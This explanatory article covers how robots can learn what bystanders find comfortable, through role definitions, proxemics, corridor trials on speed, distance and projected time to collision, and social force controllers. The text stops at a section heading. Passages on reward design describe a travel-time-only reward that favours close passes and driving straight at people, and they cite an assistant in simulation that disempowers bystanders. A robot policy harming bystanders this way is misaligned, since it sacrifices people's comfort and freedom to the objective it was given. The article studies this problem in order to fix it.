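# Learning What Bystanders Find Comfortable Around Robots

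## Who bystanders are and why their preferences are hard to learn

Mobile robots now carry groceries along pavements, scrub the floors of railway stations and move goods through hospitals and warehouses. Most of the people they meet are bystanders, who share a space with a robot without using or supervising it. Bystanders may want the robot to slow down, keep further away or move more predictably, and these preferences vary with the person and the place. Engineers who want a robot to respect these preferences have difficulty learning them. A customer can rate the delivery and an operator can correct the robot, but a pedestrian it passes usually walks on without giving any feedback.

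Regulation does little to fill the gap. According to MassRobotics' *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces*, a summary of a September 2025 workshop in Boston, most existing rules treat robots as products, vehicles or pilots. None of those categories suits a machine that operates among "non-consenting members of the public".

### Bystanders, users and the cases in between

Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) identified the bystander role early. In *Human-Robot Interaction*, Scholtz and Bahrami (2003) set out to develop a way to evaluate robots from the bystander's perspective. They used five roles. A supervisor oversees robots and intervenes when something goes wrong, an operator steers or reprograms a robot, a mechanic maintains its hardware, and a teammate shares a task with it. A bystander has no formal training with the robot but has to coexist with it, so they need some idea of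 what it will do next.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin and colleagues (2020) proposed a more recent term, "incidentally copresent person" (InCoP), for a conference workshop called *The Forgotten in HRI*. They argued that the field had mostly studied users in laboratories and should also study people who merely "find themselves in coincidental presence with robots". Later work, such as *Walking with Robots* (2026), often treats the two terms as equivalent. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) includes in this group pedestrians who have to walk around a robot, workers who share the street with it and onlookers who watch from a distance.

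It is sometimes harder to say who counts as a bystander. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at the front door of an apartment building. *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025), a doctoral thesis on Starship delivery robots, describes the customer as having a formal relationship with the company. The customer places an order in an app, follows the robot's progress and unlocks it on arrival. A neighbour who has to squeeze past the robot has no such relationship and is a bystander, at least until the customer asks the neighbour to fetch the bag. *RobotValues* (2026), which tests household robots in situations where human values conflict, counts neighbours and visitors as stakeholders only if the robot's immediate choice directly affects their body, possessions, schedule, routine, access to information or well-being. This includes a neighbour who cannot get out of the door, but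 not one who dislikes the idea of delivery robots and never meets one.

A warehouse picker, who collects goods from shelves to fill orders, can be a teammate to one robot and a bystander to another. If a robot follows the picker and carries the bins, the two are teammates. The picker is a bystander to a robot that serves the next aisle and keeps crossing the picker's path, because the picker neither uses nor supervises it. Yet this bystander has probably had safety training, sees the same machines every day and has a manager to complain to. Lack of training, which Scholtz and Bahrami treat as part of the bystander role, is therefore a poor test of who is a bystander. A better test is the person's relationship to a particular robot, which may differ for the next one.

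The hospital visitor is a borderline case between bystander and supervisor. *Towards Intuitive Verbal and Non-Verbal Communication for Incidental Robot-Human Encounters* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Hackbarth and colleagues, 2020) addresses chance meetings with robots in clinic hallways. If a visitor there holds up a hand and the robot stops, the visitor has controlled it for a few seconds. But the visitor cannot change its route or speed limit, which a staff member or a remote operator can do. The visitor may not know that such an operator exists. Several passers-by whom Dobrosovestnova interviewed about Starship robots did not.

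In *Beyond the User*, Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan (2025) describe this variety with a borrowed term, "subject position", meaning a role that researchers or developers define by its relation to a technology. They sort the positions around public robots into three "ecologies". The Service ecology contains customers, vendors, maintenance staff and remote operators. Street Life contains the people the robot passes. Public Discourse contains citizens, journalists, policymakers and others who argue about robots, including some who have never encountered one.

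The thesis version further divides people on the street by how they travel, whom they are with, what social category others see them in, what work they are doing, and whether they choose to help, bully or explore the robot. According to the thesis, both "bystander" and "InCoP" make people sound more passive than they are. People also change roles. A vendor who loads a robot at noon may have to walk around one at five and complain about it online in the evening.

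These distinctions affect what a robot can learn, because it has trouble detecting much of what a passer-by notices at once. People see that two walkers are together and go around the pair. While following a Starship robot, Dobrosovestnova watched it head dangerously towards a pane of glass that two workers were carrying. A pedestrian would have understood why the workers needed more room. Better sensing would raise another problem, because a robot has to identify people as elderly or disabled before it can give them extra space, and the thesis leaves open whether it should classify them.

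### Comfort, safety and distance

Comfort is how safe and at ease a person feels near a robot, while objective safety is freedom from collision and injury, whatever the person feels. A robot that always brakes in time can still pass close enough to frighten someone, and a slow, quiet robot can hit the heel of a person who felt at ease. Scholtz and Bahrami give the example of a driver who notices that nobody is at the wheel of the car in the next lane and then has to merge in front of it. The driver may feel uncomfortable even if the car would yield flawlessly.

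The survey by Zeng and colleagues illustrates the separation. They showed 345 people in Germany and Japan the same still image of an autonomous cleaning robot, with a description of an encounter. On a seven-point scale of physical threat, the Japanese participants averaged 3.27 and the German participants 2.52. Since everyone saw the same robot, the difference must come from the respondents, or perhaps partly from how people in the two countries use rating scales. The participants rated an imagined encounter and never stood next to the robot.

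The usual reference point for distance is proxemics, the study of how people use space with one another. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the word in 1963, described four zones.

| Zone | Distance between two people | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 0.46 m | embracing, touching, whispering |
| Personal | 0.46 to 1.2 m | good friends and family |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.7 m | acquaintances |
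| Public | beyond 3.7 m | public speaking |

Hall was describing distances between people, and he did not mean the figures as strict limits. The distances also vary by culture. On average, Romanians, Hungarians and Saudis prefer to keep a stranger more than 1.2 m away, while Argentines, Peruvians, Ukrainians and Bulgarians are content with less than 0.9 m. Researchers have to test whether people apply the same distances to a wheeled robot.

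Buildings also limit how much distance a robot can keep. The cleaning robot in the survey is at least 80 cm across. In a corridor two metres wide, with a pedestrian who takes up about 50 cm, the gap between them cannot exceed 70 cm even if both stay right against opposite walls, which is well inside Hall's personal zone. A robot with a fixed minimum distance of 1.2 m could never pass anyone there.

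A momentary feeling also differs from a considered preference. Someone who jumps when a robot comes round a corner may have no objection to it a minute later. Someone else may feel nothing as it passes but believe, on reflection, that pavements should be kept for people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which deals with AI in general, treats preferences as layered over different time spans and finds it unclear which layer a system should take as authoritative. It adds that interaction both reveals and shapes preferences. Residents who have spent a year walking around a delivery robot, for example, may report no discomfort, but their answers alone would not show whether they had come to like it or given up objecting.

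The main outcome in the survey by Zeng and colleagues is closer to a considered preference. They measured "existence acceptance", a person's passive approval of a robot's presence, by asking whether participants would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city. Average acceptance was 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. A designer cannot infer from these ratings how close or how fast a robot may approach.

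### What the robot is trying to achieve

To act on any of this, a robot needs a policy, which is a rule for turning what it senses into actions. A very simple policy might be to slow down whenever a person is less than two metres ahead, but policies are often trained neural networks. Engineers often train a policy with a reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour. Training adjusts the policy to make that score as high as possible.

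If engineers leave bystanders' discomfort out of a robot's score, training can favour behaviour that makes people uncomfortable. For example, a delivery robot might lose one point for every second of travel and 1,000 points for a collision. Passing a pedestrian at 30 cm takes ten seconds, and passing at one metre takes twelve. Neither causes a collision, so the close pass scores −10 and the wide one −12, and training favours the close pass. The engineers can add a penalty for discomfort, but to set it they need to know what bystanders find uncomfortable and how many seconds of delay are justified to avoid it.

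Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied a similar omission in simulated grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant's basic objective was to raise the user's "empowerment", roughly the influence that the user's actions have on what happens next, without considering the bystander's. In 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the condition, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant. The simulated bystanders had goals but no feelings, so the experiment concerns their freedom to act and cannot measure comfort. It does show that an assistant can harm a bystander unintentionally, by helping someone else.

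"Third-party alignment" is a useful working term for how well a robot's conduct fits what people affected by it, but without authority over it, would accept. The term does not appear to be established, and related literature uses other words. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, where its goals fit those of society and take into account everyone it affects. A robot that delivers on time by forcing walkers off the kerb is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

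Social alignment is broader than third-party alignment because it also counts the benefits to operators and customers. A robot that delivers medicine quickly might benefit society overall and still behave in ways that the people it crowds would not accept. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) classes as misalignment any robot behaviour that violates the values of stakeholders or society, even when the user means well. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) uses a narrower term, "third-party sycophancy", for AI systems that defer to a caregiver's preference at the expense of the patient's care. Third-party sycophancy requires a user to express a preference for the wrong option, but a robot can also fail a bystander when nobody has expressed a preference.

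### What a step aside can mean

A supervisor who thinks a robot has come too close can stop it, steer it away or change its settings. Each correction pairs something the robot did with a judgement on it, and with enough of these pairs, a learning method can estimate what the supervisor wants. A bystander reacts less directly, with a glance, a slower step or a change of path, and even an obvious reaction needs interpretation. Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, describe self-driving shuttle buses that kept blocking the road near a school, where parents dropping off their children honked at them. The honking expressed annoyance, but people had to work out the remedy, and the operators moved the start of the service to after the morning rush.

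Asking bystanders directly helps, within limits. Scholtz and Bahrami gave 20 students ten minutes each with one of four versions of Sony's robot dog AIBO, some of which responded to commands partly at random. Students with the erratic versions were reluctant to call the behaviour random, and some blamed themselves for not understanding it. With five students per version, the result is only suggestive, and because the students pressed buttons and gave commands, they were closer to users than to bystanders. If the tendency is general, though, some people will excuse behaviour they could fairly complain about.

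Consider one trace in detail. A robot drives down the middle of an office corridor, and a woman walking towards it moves half a metre to her right. She may dislike having the robot so close. She may be polite, and do the same for anyone pushing a trolley. Or she may have been about to turn into an office on that side. The robot's sensors record the same movement in each case, but the robot should draw a different lesson from each:

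- If she dislikes closeness, it should leave more room next time, or pass more slowly.
- If she was being polite, the distance may have been fine and the effort of making way was the cost. The robot should move over first, before she has to.
- If she had already planned the turn, it should change nothing.

The sidestep is weak evidence of her reasons. Suppose the robot starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third, and that each would produce the sidestep nine times out of ten. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities given new evidence, leaves all three at one third, so the robot has learned nothing about why she moved. Now suppose she opens a door on the right, which would happen nine times in ten if she had planned the turn and one time in ten otherwise. The probability of the planned turn rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 82 per cent. Dislike and politeness remain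 equally likely, at about 9 per cent each.

Telling whether a person stepped aside out of courtesy or because she dislikes closeness takes a different kind of observation. If the robot moves well over before she reacts the next time they meet, someone who dislikes closeness has less reason to step aside, while a habitually courteous person might do it anyway. This test requires the robot to meet her again, or its designers to assume that other people resemble her. It also leaves out the possibility that she stepped aside because she could not tell which side the robot would take. In that case, more legible motion (motion that reveals the robot's intention early) might help her more than extra space.

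A robot that interprets every sidestep as dislike will swerve around people who are only going into their offices, perhaps into someone else's path, while one that ignores sidesteps will keep crowding people who mind. A reward function that counts only travel time makes this worse, because people who step aside clear the robot's way and raise its score. Training can then favour driving straight at people because they tend to move.

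## Corridor trials: how distance, speed and time to collision affect comfort

Since a sidestep can have several causes, some researchers ask people how comfortable they were. In a corridor trial, a robot passes a volunteer, the volunteer rates the encounter, and the researchers compare the rating with the robot's recorded motion. A robot in the street cannot collect ratings from passersby, but it can measure its own speed and its distance from them. If those measurements predict volunteers' ratings well, the robot can use them to estimate how comfortable passersby are.

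### One volunteer, one robot and a hidden driver

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, tested this idea at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan. A volunteer and a wheeled robot moved towards each other along a corridor 3.2 m wide. The robot travelled at a constant 1.4 m/s, about normal walking pace, or 2.8 m/s, about jogging pace. An operator steered it by remote control around the volunteer and then back to the middle of the corridor, though the volunteers believed it drove itself. After each pass, the volunteer rated it from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable).

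The 32 volunteers were split into two speed groups of 16, and each volunteer made five passes at their group's speed. The researchers lost the data from two passes, which left 158. The volunteers were 26 years old on average, and 20 of them were already familiar with mobile robots. Before the trials, they rated their trust in robots to operate safely at 3.84 out of 5 on average. A random sample of passers-by would probably include more people who are frail or wary of robots.

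Comfort averaged 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. The gap was widest on the first pass, at 4.25 against 3.44, and by the fifth pass both groups averaged 3.81. Neither group's trend was statistically significant, and Jafari and colleagues found no evidence that people got used to the robot. Five passes are too few to tell whether the difference between the speeds would last.

The researchers chose high speeds because they expected people's ratings of a slow robot to vary too much to show any pattern, and ratings of a fast robot to agree more. But the ratings were more spread out at 2.8 m/s (a standard deviation of 1.12) than at 1.4 m/s (0.94).

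### Projected time to collision

One variable measured in the corridor trials, projected time to collision (PTTC), combines distance and speed. Jafari and Liu (2024), in *Pedestrians' safety using projected time-to-collision to electric scooters*, had adapted it from research on car traffic, where time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they close it. That definition works for cars in the same lane but not for a robot and a person who will pass a metre apart, because they will never collide. PTTC instead uses the rate at which the straight-line distance between them shrinks, whether or not their paths meet.

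Let **d** be the arrow from the pedestrian to the robot, and **v** the pedestrian's velocity relative to the robot. The closing speed is the part of **v** that points along **d**, which is **d**·**v** / |**d**|. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives

PTTC = |**d**|² / (**d**·**v**).

In a corridor, suppose the two are a distance *x* apart lengthwise and *y* apart sideways, and that both keep going straight. If *u* is the sum of their speeds, the formula becomes

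PTTC = (*x*² + *y*²) / (*xu*).

For a head-on approach, *y* is zero, so PTTC is *x*/*u*. The table gives example values for a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, which makes *u* 2.8 m/s with the slower robot and 4.2 m/s with the faster one.

| Distance apart along the corridor | Head-on, robot at 1.4 m/s | Head-on, robot at 2.8 m/s | Offset by 1 m, robot at 1.4 m/s | Offset by 1 m, robot at 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
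| 4.2 m | 1.50 s | 1.00 s | 1.59 s | 1.06 s |
| 2.0 m | 0.71 s | 0.48 s | 0.89 s | 0.60 s |
| 1.0 m | 0.36 s | 0.24 s | 0.71 s | 0.48 s |
| 0.5 m | 0.18 s | 0.12 s | 0.89 s | 0.60 s |

In the head-on case, PTTC keeps falling until somebody swerves or they collide. With an offset, it falls and then rises again, because the straight-line distance hardly shrinks once the two are nearly side by side. PTTC is lowest when *x* equals *y*, where it is 2*y*/*u*, twice the sideways distance divided by the combined speed. For a one-metre offset, this minimum is 0.71 seconds with the slow robot and 0.48 seconds with the fast one. The fast robot would have to pass 1.5 m away to give the pedestrian the same 0.71 seconds.

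The real passes roughly matched this simple geometry. At 1.4 m/s, the robot's closest distance averaged 0.95 m and its minimum PTTC averaged 0.71 seconds. At 2.8 m/s, the averages were 1.02 m and 0.53 seconds.

### Six measurements of the same pass

Jafari and colleagues used distance correlation to compare the comfort ratings with six variables. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and detects both straight and curved relationships, but does not give their direction. To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, they shuffled the ratings 1,000 times. The *p* value is roughly the proportion of shuffles that produced a correlation at least as strong.

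| Variable | Distance correlation with comfort | *p* | Pattern in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum PTTC | 0.269 | 0.002 | More time, more comfort |
| Minimum distance | 0.219 | below 0.011 | Steep rise around 0.5 m, then flatter |
| Robot speed | 0.214 | below 0.001 | Faster, less comfort |
| Distance at the moment of minimum PTTC | 0.196 | 0.033 | Highest between 1.0 and 1.5 m |
| Lateral distance when level with the person | 0.167 | 0.132 | Highest around 0.75 to 1.0 m |
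| Maximum curvature of the robot's path | 0.107 | 0.732 | Highest at a moderate curve |

Minimum PTTC had the strongest correlation with comfort, but only by a small margin. All six correlations are modest, so most of the variation in comfort comes from other sources, such as the volunteers' temperaments.

The *p* values are also smaller than they should be. Shuffling treats the 158 passes as independent, although each volunteer contributed about five of them and a nervous person may give five low ratings. This matters most for speed, because each volunteer met the robot at only one speed, so the comparison is between two groups of 16 people. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), which appears to use the same remote-controlled trials, compares the two groups person by person, and the difference in comfort is no longer significant (*p*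 = 0.13).

The variables also overlap. If both parties go straight, the minimum distance equals the lateral distance, the distance at minimum PTTC is about 1.4 times the lateral distance, and minimum PTTC is twice the lateral distance divided by the combined speed. Steering in real passes changes these relationships a little, but the four measurements are still far from independent evidence.

Curvature has the weakest support. It is one divided by the radius of the robot's tightest turn, and comfort peaked when that radius was roughly a metre. Jafari and colleagues note that this resembles a virtual reality result from Greenberg, González-Bravo and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Mobile Robot Passing-Motion Path Curvature on Human Affective States*, in which people preferred moderately curved paths to very gentle or very sharp ones. However, the peak in Jafari and colleagues' data could easily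 be due to chance, because shuffled ratings gave a correlation at least as strong as the observed one almost three times in four (*p* = 0.732).

### How well the measurements predict comfort

A robot needs a usable estimate more than it needs a correlation. Jafari and colleagues therefore built three rules to predict whether a person was comfortable, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as comfortable and anything lower as uncomfortable:

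- The distance rule predicts comfort if the robot stayed at least 1 m away.
- The PTTC rule predicts comfort if minimum PTTC was at least 0.7 seconds.
- The composite rule gives a pass up to two points for each of the six variables and predicts comfort if the total is four or more.

The researchers assigned the points by looking at plots of the ratings. A speed of 1.4 m/s gets two points and 2.8 m/s gets none, so a slow pass already has half the points needed to reach the threshold. A lateral distance between 0.75 and 1.0 m gets two points, while a wider pass gets only one.

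They applied all three rules to the 145 passes with complete data. Volunteers had rated 95 of these passes comfortable and 50 uncomfortable. The figures below are recalculated from the published counts and include, for comparison, a fourth rule that always predicts comfort.

| | Always "comfortable" | Distance rule | PTTC rule | Composite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: all predictions that were right | 65.5% | 56.6% | 49.7% | 66.2% |
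| Precision: predictions of comfort that were right | 65.5% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| Recall: comfortable passes identified | 100% | 49.5% | 33.7% | 67.4% |
| Specificity: uncomfortable passes identified | 0% | 70% | 80% | 64% |
| F1 score: combines precision and recall | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Uncomfortable passes missed, out of 50 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 18 |

The composite rule was right in 96 of 145 cases. A robot that assumed everyone was comfortable would have been right in 95. It would also have had a higher F1 score, the measure Jafari and colleagues use to judge that the composite rule has the best balance. A rule can score well on both accuracy and F1 by predicting the more common answer, and here most people were comfortable.

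The composite rule is somewhat informative. When it predicted comfort, 64 of 82 passes (78 per cent) were comfortable, compared with 31 of 63 (49 per cent) when it predicted discomfort. Jafari and colleagues summarise this as an odds ratio of 3.67, because the odds of comfort were about 3.6 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 1 in the second. If a robot slowed down whenever the rule predicted discomfort, about half of its slowdowns would be unnecessary.

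The worst mistake for a bystander is probably the one in the last row of the table, where the robot classifies an uncomfortable person as comfortable and carries on. Of the three rules, the composite rule made this mistake most often. The PTTC rule made it least often, but mainly because it predicted discomfort for 103 of the 145 passes. Its 0.7-second threshold is hard to reach at 2.8 m/s, and more than three quarters of the fast passes fell below it. The rule therefore came close to equating speed with discomfort, although at least half of the fast passes received a 4 or a 5.

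The published comparison swaps precision and recall for all three rules and miscalculates their specificity. For the composite rule, the counts give a precision of 0.781 and a recall of 0.674. Its specificity should be 32 divided by 50, or 0.64. The published value of 0.508 is 32 divided by 63, which is the share of discomfort predictions that were correct. Because of the swap, the paper reports that all three rules found at least three quarters of the comfortable passes, when the PTTC rule found only a third.

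Jafari and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the rules on the same passes they had used to design them, so the thresholds and points may fit quirks of these 32 people. A fair test would need new volunteers, because holding back some passes by the same people would still test the rules on people whose other passes had shaped them. The composite rule beat a constant answer by only one pass in 145, so even a small drop in accuracy could erase its advantage.

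### Why studies disagree about passing distance

The Taiwanese trials suggest that a robot can pass too far away as well as too close, with an optimum lateral distance of around 0.75 to 1.0 m. At Eindhoven University of Technology, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) found instead that comfort rose with distance and then levelled off. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, 32 people walked along a taped line while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, drove past at 0.35 m/s. It passed at nine distances, from 50 to 130 cm, measured between the centres of the person and the robot. On a seven-point scale, average comfort rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm. Beyond 90 cm, an extra 10 cm made no significant difference.

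They described the relationship with an upside-down bell curve:

comfort = 1 + *a*(1 − exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)).

*d* is the distance, *a* sets how high comfort can rise and *σ* sets how quickly it rises with distance. For passes in which the robot came closer each time, *a* was 5.71 and *σ* was 44.2 cm. The formula gives a comfort of 3.7 at 50 cm, 5.6 at 80 cm and 6.5 at 110 cm. Comfort increases more than twice as much between 50 and 80 cm as between 80 and 110 cm, and the curve levels off but never falls.

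The order of the passes also affected ratings. They averaged 5.64 when the robot came closer from one pass to the next and 6.19 when it moved further away, although the distances were the same. Neggers and colleagues suggest that people were comparing each pass with the previous one. If so, ratings depend on the change in distance as well as the distance itself, and a robot cannot infer a fixed personal boundary from them.

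Jafari and colleagues cite an older experiment in support of an optimum. In *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (2006), Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt had a robot pass ten people in a corridor in Stockholm at lateral distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m. The 0.4 m pass scored highest, at 4.25 out of 5, but they tested nothing wider, so the experiment cannot show whether comfort would have fallen at a metre. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (2021), Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues plotted the Stockholm ratings with their own and found that both followed the same rising curve.

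The disagreement may be due to chance, since the correlation with lateral distance in Taiwan was not significant and the group of widest passes was small. It may also come from how the distances were set. The researchers in Eindhoven decided how far away the robot would pass, while in Taiwan the distance depended on where the operator steered and where the volunteer chose to walk. A volunteer who was afraid of the robot might have kept close to the wall, producing a wide pass and a low rating. Many such passes would make wide passes look uncomfortable even if extra distance always helped.

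Pacchierotti and colleagues saw this behaviour in two of their ten participants, who were very uncomfortable with the robot, walked slowly and kept a large distance from it. The Eindhoven design is therefore better for estimating how distance affects comfort. A robot in the street collects data more like the Taiwanese data, in which people's feelings also affect the distance.

The Stockholm participants also responded to what the robot's movement seemed to mean. When the required distance was small, the robot sometimes didn't need to swerve, and some people complained that it had ignored them. At the widest setting it made an obvious detour, which some people found reassuring and others excessive. One said that "the robot was paying too much attention to him". The five participants out of ten who had technical backgrounds walked faster than the others and scored 0.3 m marginally higher than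 0.4 m. The groups are too small to establish a difference, but the comments suggest that a wide pass has a drawback if it takes the robot a long time.

### Speed, and robots that come from behind

Neggers and colleagues also varied speed in their study of walking people. They used an industrial robot at 0.35, 0.8, 1.25 and 1.7 m/s and analysed ratings from 21 people. Participants were generally less comfortable at higher speeds, but they liked 0.35 m/s less than 0.8 m/s when the robot was more than 80 cm away. The researchers suspect that participants were tired of waiting for the robot to finish, or wondered why it was moving so slowly after they had seen it go faster.

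*No Need for Speed?* (Song, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dip in comfort at the slowest speed with a delivery robot. Each participant stood in a corridor beside an open door while the robot drove straight at them, and stepped through the door when staying felt uncomfortable or unsafe. Comfort averaged 5.48 out of 7 at 0.45 m/s, rose to 5.77 at 0.9 m/s and then fell to 2.84 at 3.1 m/s. Safety ratings, by contrast, were highest at the slowest speed (6.33) and fell steadily to 2.60 at the fastest. The dip in comfort is small, and the sample size is unclear because the abstract reports 11 participants in this experiment and the main text reports 26.

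People stepped aside at a greater distance from a faster robot, on average 1.48 m at the slowest speed and 4.56 m at the fastest. Dividing each average distance by the robot's speed gives the time left before a collision, which fell from 3.3 seconds at 0.45 m/s to 1.8 seconds at 1.3 m/s and stayed between about 1.5 and 1.8 seconds at all higher speeds. People seem to have reacted to distance when the robot moved very slowly, and at walking pace and above they kept a roughly constant margin of time. This fits the idea behind PTTC, at least for a robot that approaches from the front.

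Song and colleagues also ran a video version of the experiment, in which people watched the robot approach and pressed a button when they would change course. From the videos, they derived that a robot should signal which way it will go at a distance of 4.34 m plus 0.65 m for each mile per hour. At 4 mph (1.8 m/s), a robot following this formula would signal at 6.9 m, more than twice the 3.15 m at which people in the real corridor stepped aside. The tasks were not identical, because the camera was moving forward and the people in the corridor were standing still.

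After showing the videos, the researchers asked viewers which speed they preferred. The most common choice was 5 mph (2.2 m/s), although viewers had rated it 4.46 for comfort, against 5.58 for 2 mph. Some people evidently want a robot to move faster than the speed they find most comfortable, so a robot that maximised comfort ratings would be slower than they would choose.

Behaviour in real crowds also changes with robot speed. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* analyses recordings of robots moving among pedestrians. For each extra metre per second of robot speed, the minimum distance between people and the robot grew by about 0.4 m in sparse and moderately dense crowds, but by only 0.2 m in dense crowds. The increase was probably smaller in dense crowds because people had less room to move away. A robot that treated it as a sign of greater tolerance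 would therefore intrude most on the people least able to move away.

Neggers and colleagues recorded participants' paths and found that people moved further from the robot when it started close to them, but how far they moved did not predict the comfort rating they then gave. Stepping away may have already relieved their discomfort, or they may have done it without thinking. Either way, the result supports the view that it is hard to infer a person's preference from a sidestep.

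PTTC is a poor guide to comfort when a robot approaches from behind. Suppose a robot at 2.8 m/s overtakes someone walking at 1.4 m/s, a metre to the side. The closing speed is the difference between their speeds, so minimum PTTC is 2 / 1.4, or 1.43 seconds. That is three times the value for the same robot coming from the front, so a controller based on PTTC would treat overtaking as more comfortable. Neggers and colleagues found the reverse, with average comfort of 4.55 out of 7 for overtaking and 5.51 for passing. Their robot often failed to get ahead of the walker in the short test area, but people still liked it less when it came from behind. In the earlier scooter research, Jafari and Liu found a strong correlation between PTTC and how safe people felt when the scooter approached head-on, but none when it overtook them.

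The likely reason is that people cannot see what is behind them. In the Eindhoven experiments with standing people, the humanoid robot scored 5.47 when it passed in front and 4.19 when it passed behind. Some participants said they could hear it, and even feel the floor vibrate, without knowing where it was going. A robot approaching from behind would need a different measure of comfort, or at least a larger margin.

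Engineers already use some of these results. According to the review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, the Eindhoven curves for speed and distance are available as software that scores how a robot passes people. These scores reflect the conditions of the original trials, which took place in a laboratory with mostly young participants who knew that a robot was about to pass.

### Putting the measure into a controller

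In their second paper, Jafari and colleagues used PTTC to steer a robot that really was autonomous. They began with the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995 to simulate pedestrians. It treats a person's movement as the result of imaginary forces. A destination attracts the person, while walls and other people repel them. A robot can use the same calculation to decide where to go. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) lists force-based methods as one of the main ways to generate a robot's motion, alongside planning and learning.

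In the standard version, the force from a pedestrian depends mostly on distance. For someone directly ahead it is

force = 125 × exp(−distance / 1.9),

in newtons, with distance in metres. The time-to-collision variant replaces distance with PTTC:

force = exp((2.5 − PTTC) / 0.3).

This force is 1 newton when PTTC is 2.5 seconds, about 28 newtons at 1.5 seconds and about 400 newtons at 0.7 seconds. Most wheeled robots cannot slide sideways, so Jafari and colleagues apply the force to a point half a metre from the robot's centre of rotation, where it can turn the robot as well as slow it down. They also prove that the robot's speed stays within bounds if each pedestrian adds only a limited amount of energy to the system. The proof does not guarantee that the robot will avoid a collision or that people will feel comfortable.

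The forces also lower the robot's target speed. The target is 2.5 m/s with no one nearby, and it shrinks exponentially as the forces add up. Ignoring the walls, a PTTC of one second reduces the target to about 0.9 m/s in the time-based version, and 0.7 seconds reduces it to about 0.1 m/s. In the distance-based version with these settings, the force from one pedestrian never exceeds 125 newtons, so one person can't lower the target below about 1 m/s, however close they are.

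Jafari and colleagues used simulation to find settings that gave a high total of two scores. One score rewarded speed near the pedestrian, and the other, labelled comfort, was calculated from minimum PTTC. A high PTTC in the later trials therefore shows that the controller worked as designed. Only people's ratings can show whether they liked the result.

All 32 volunteers met both autonomous versions five times each, in random order. Each also met the remote-controlled robot at one of its two speeds. The averages were as follows.

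| Who or what drove | Speed near the person | Minimum PTTC | Minimum distance | Comfort (1–5) | Smoothness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 1.4 m/s | 1.42 m/s | 0.71 s | 0.95 m | 4.04 | 4.43 |
| Operator, 2.8 m/s | 2.85 m/s | 0.53 s | 1.02 m | 3.54 | 4.31 |
| Time-based social force model | 0.72 m/s | 1.01 s | 0.99 m | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Distance-based social force model | 1.85 m/s | 0.58 s | 0.73 m | 2.97 | 3.92 |

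The time-based version was significantly more comfortable than the distance-based one. It was also much slower and kept further away, so the trial does not establish that PTTC made the difference. Jafari and colleagues note that the distance-based version might do as well if they retuned it to go slower. Neither version hit anyone in 320 passes, but the distance-based one still averaged less than 3 out of 5 for comfort, so avoiding collisions was not enough to make people comfortable.

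The comparison with the human operator is stronger evidence against PTTC as a measure of comfort. The time-based robot gave people more time than the operator did at either speed, kept about the same distance and moved far more slowly. If time, distance and speed determined comfort, it should have scored highest. But volunteers preferred the operator at 1.4 m/s, and they rated the operator at 2.8 m/s as highly as the time-based robot, which moved at a quarter of that speed. The operators also weren't driving as they would have chosen to. They often slowed down near people in pilot tests, and the researchers then fixed the speed to keep the comparison controlled.

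Jafari and colleagues attribute the operator's advantage to smoothness. The time-based force rises so steeply that the robot brakes hard. In one recorded pass it slowed to 0.2 m/s before steering around the person, and in an outdoor test it stopped and rolled slightly backwards. Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because volunteers rated the distance-based version as smoother than the time-based one but less comfortable.

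The timing of the robot's reaction may also matter. In a recorded pass with the distance-based version, the pedestrian saw no reaction from the robot and changed sides to avoid it. The robot had just begun to move to the same side, so the two were again heading for each other. An operator who watches the person's approach can avoid this by choosing a side early. Neither autonomous version predicts where a pedestrian will go. Jafari and colleagues expect that adding such predictions would make the robot's movements smoother and leave people more time.

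## Learning from people who compare robot behaviours

The composite rule in the corridor trials used six measurements that researchers had chosen in advance, and it predicted comfort barely better than giving the same answer every time. In preference learning, people watch pairs of robot behaviours and pick the better one, and a neural network learns what matters by fitting a reward function to their choices. Wang, Wang and Min (2022) presented FAPL, an active form of this method that selects which pairs to ask about, in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*. They say they were the first to use active preference learning for robots that move among people.

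They wanted to replace handwritten rewards. A typical one gives the robot 1 point for reaching its goal, deducts 0.25 for a collision, and deducts up to 0.1 when the robot comes within 0.2 m of someone. Nothing else affects the score, so a robot can score well while behaving oddly, for example by repeatedly turning through 180 degrees to avoid people.

### How FAPL turns choices into a policy

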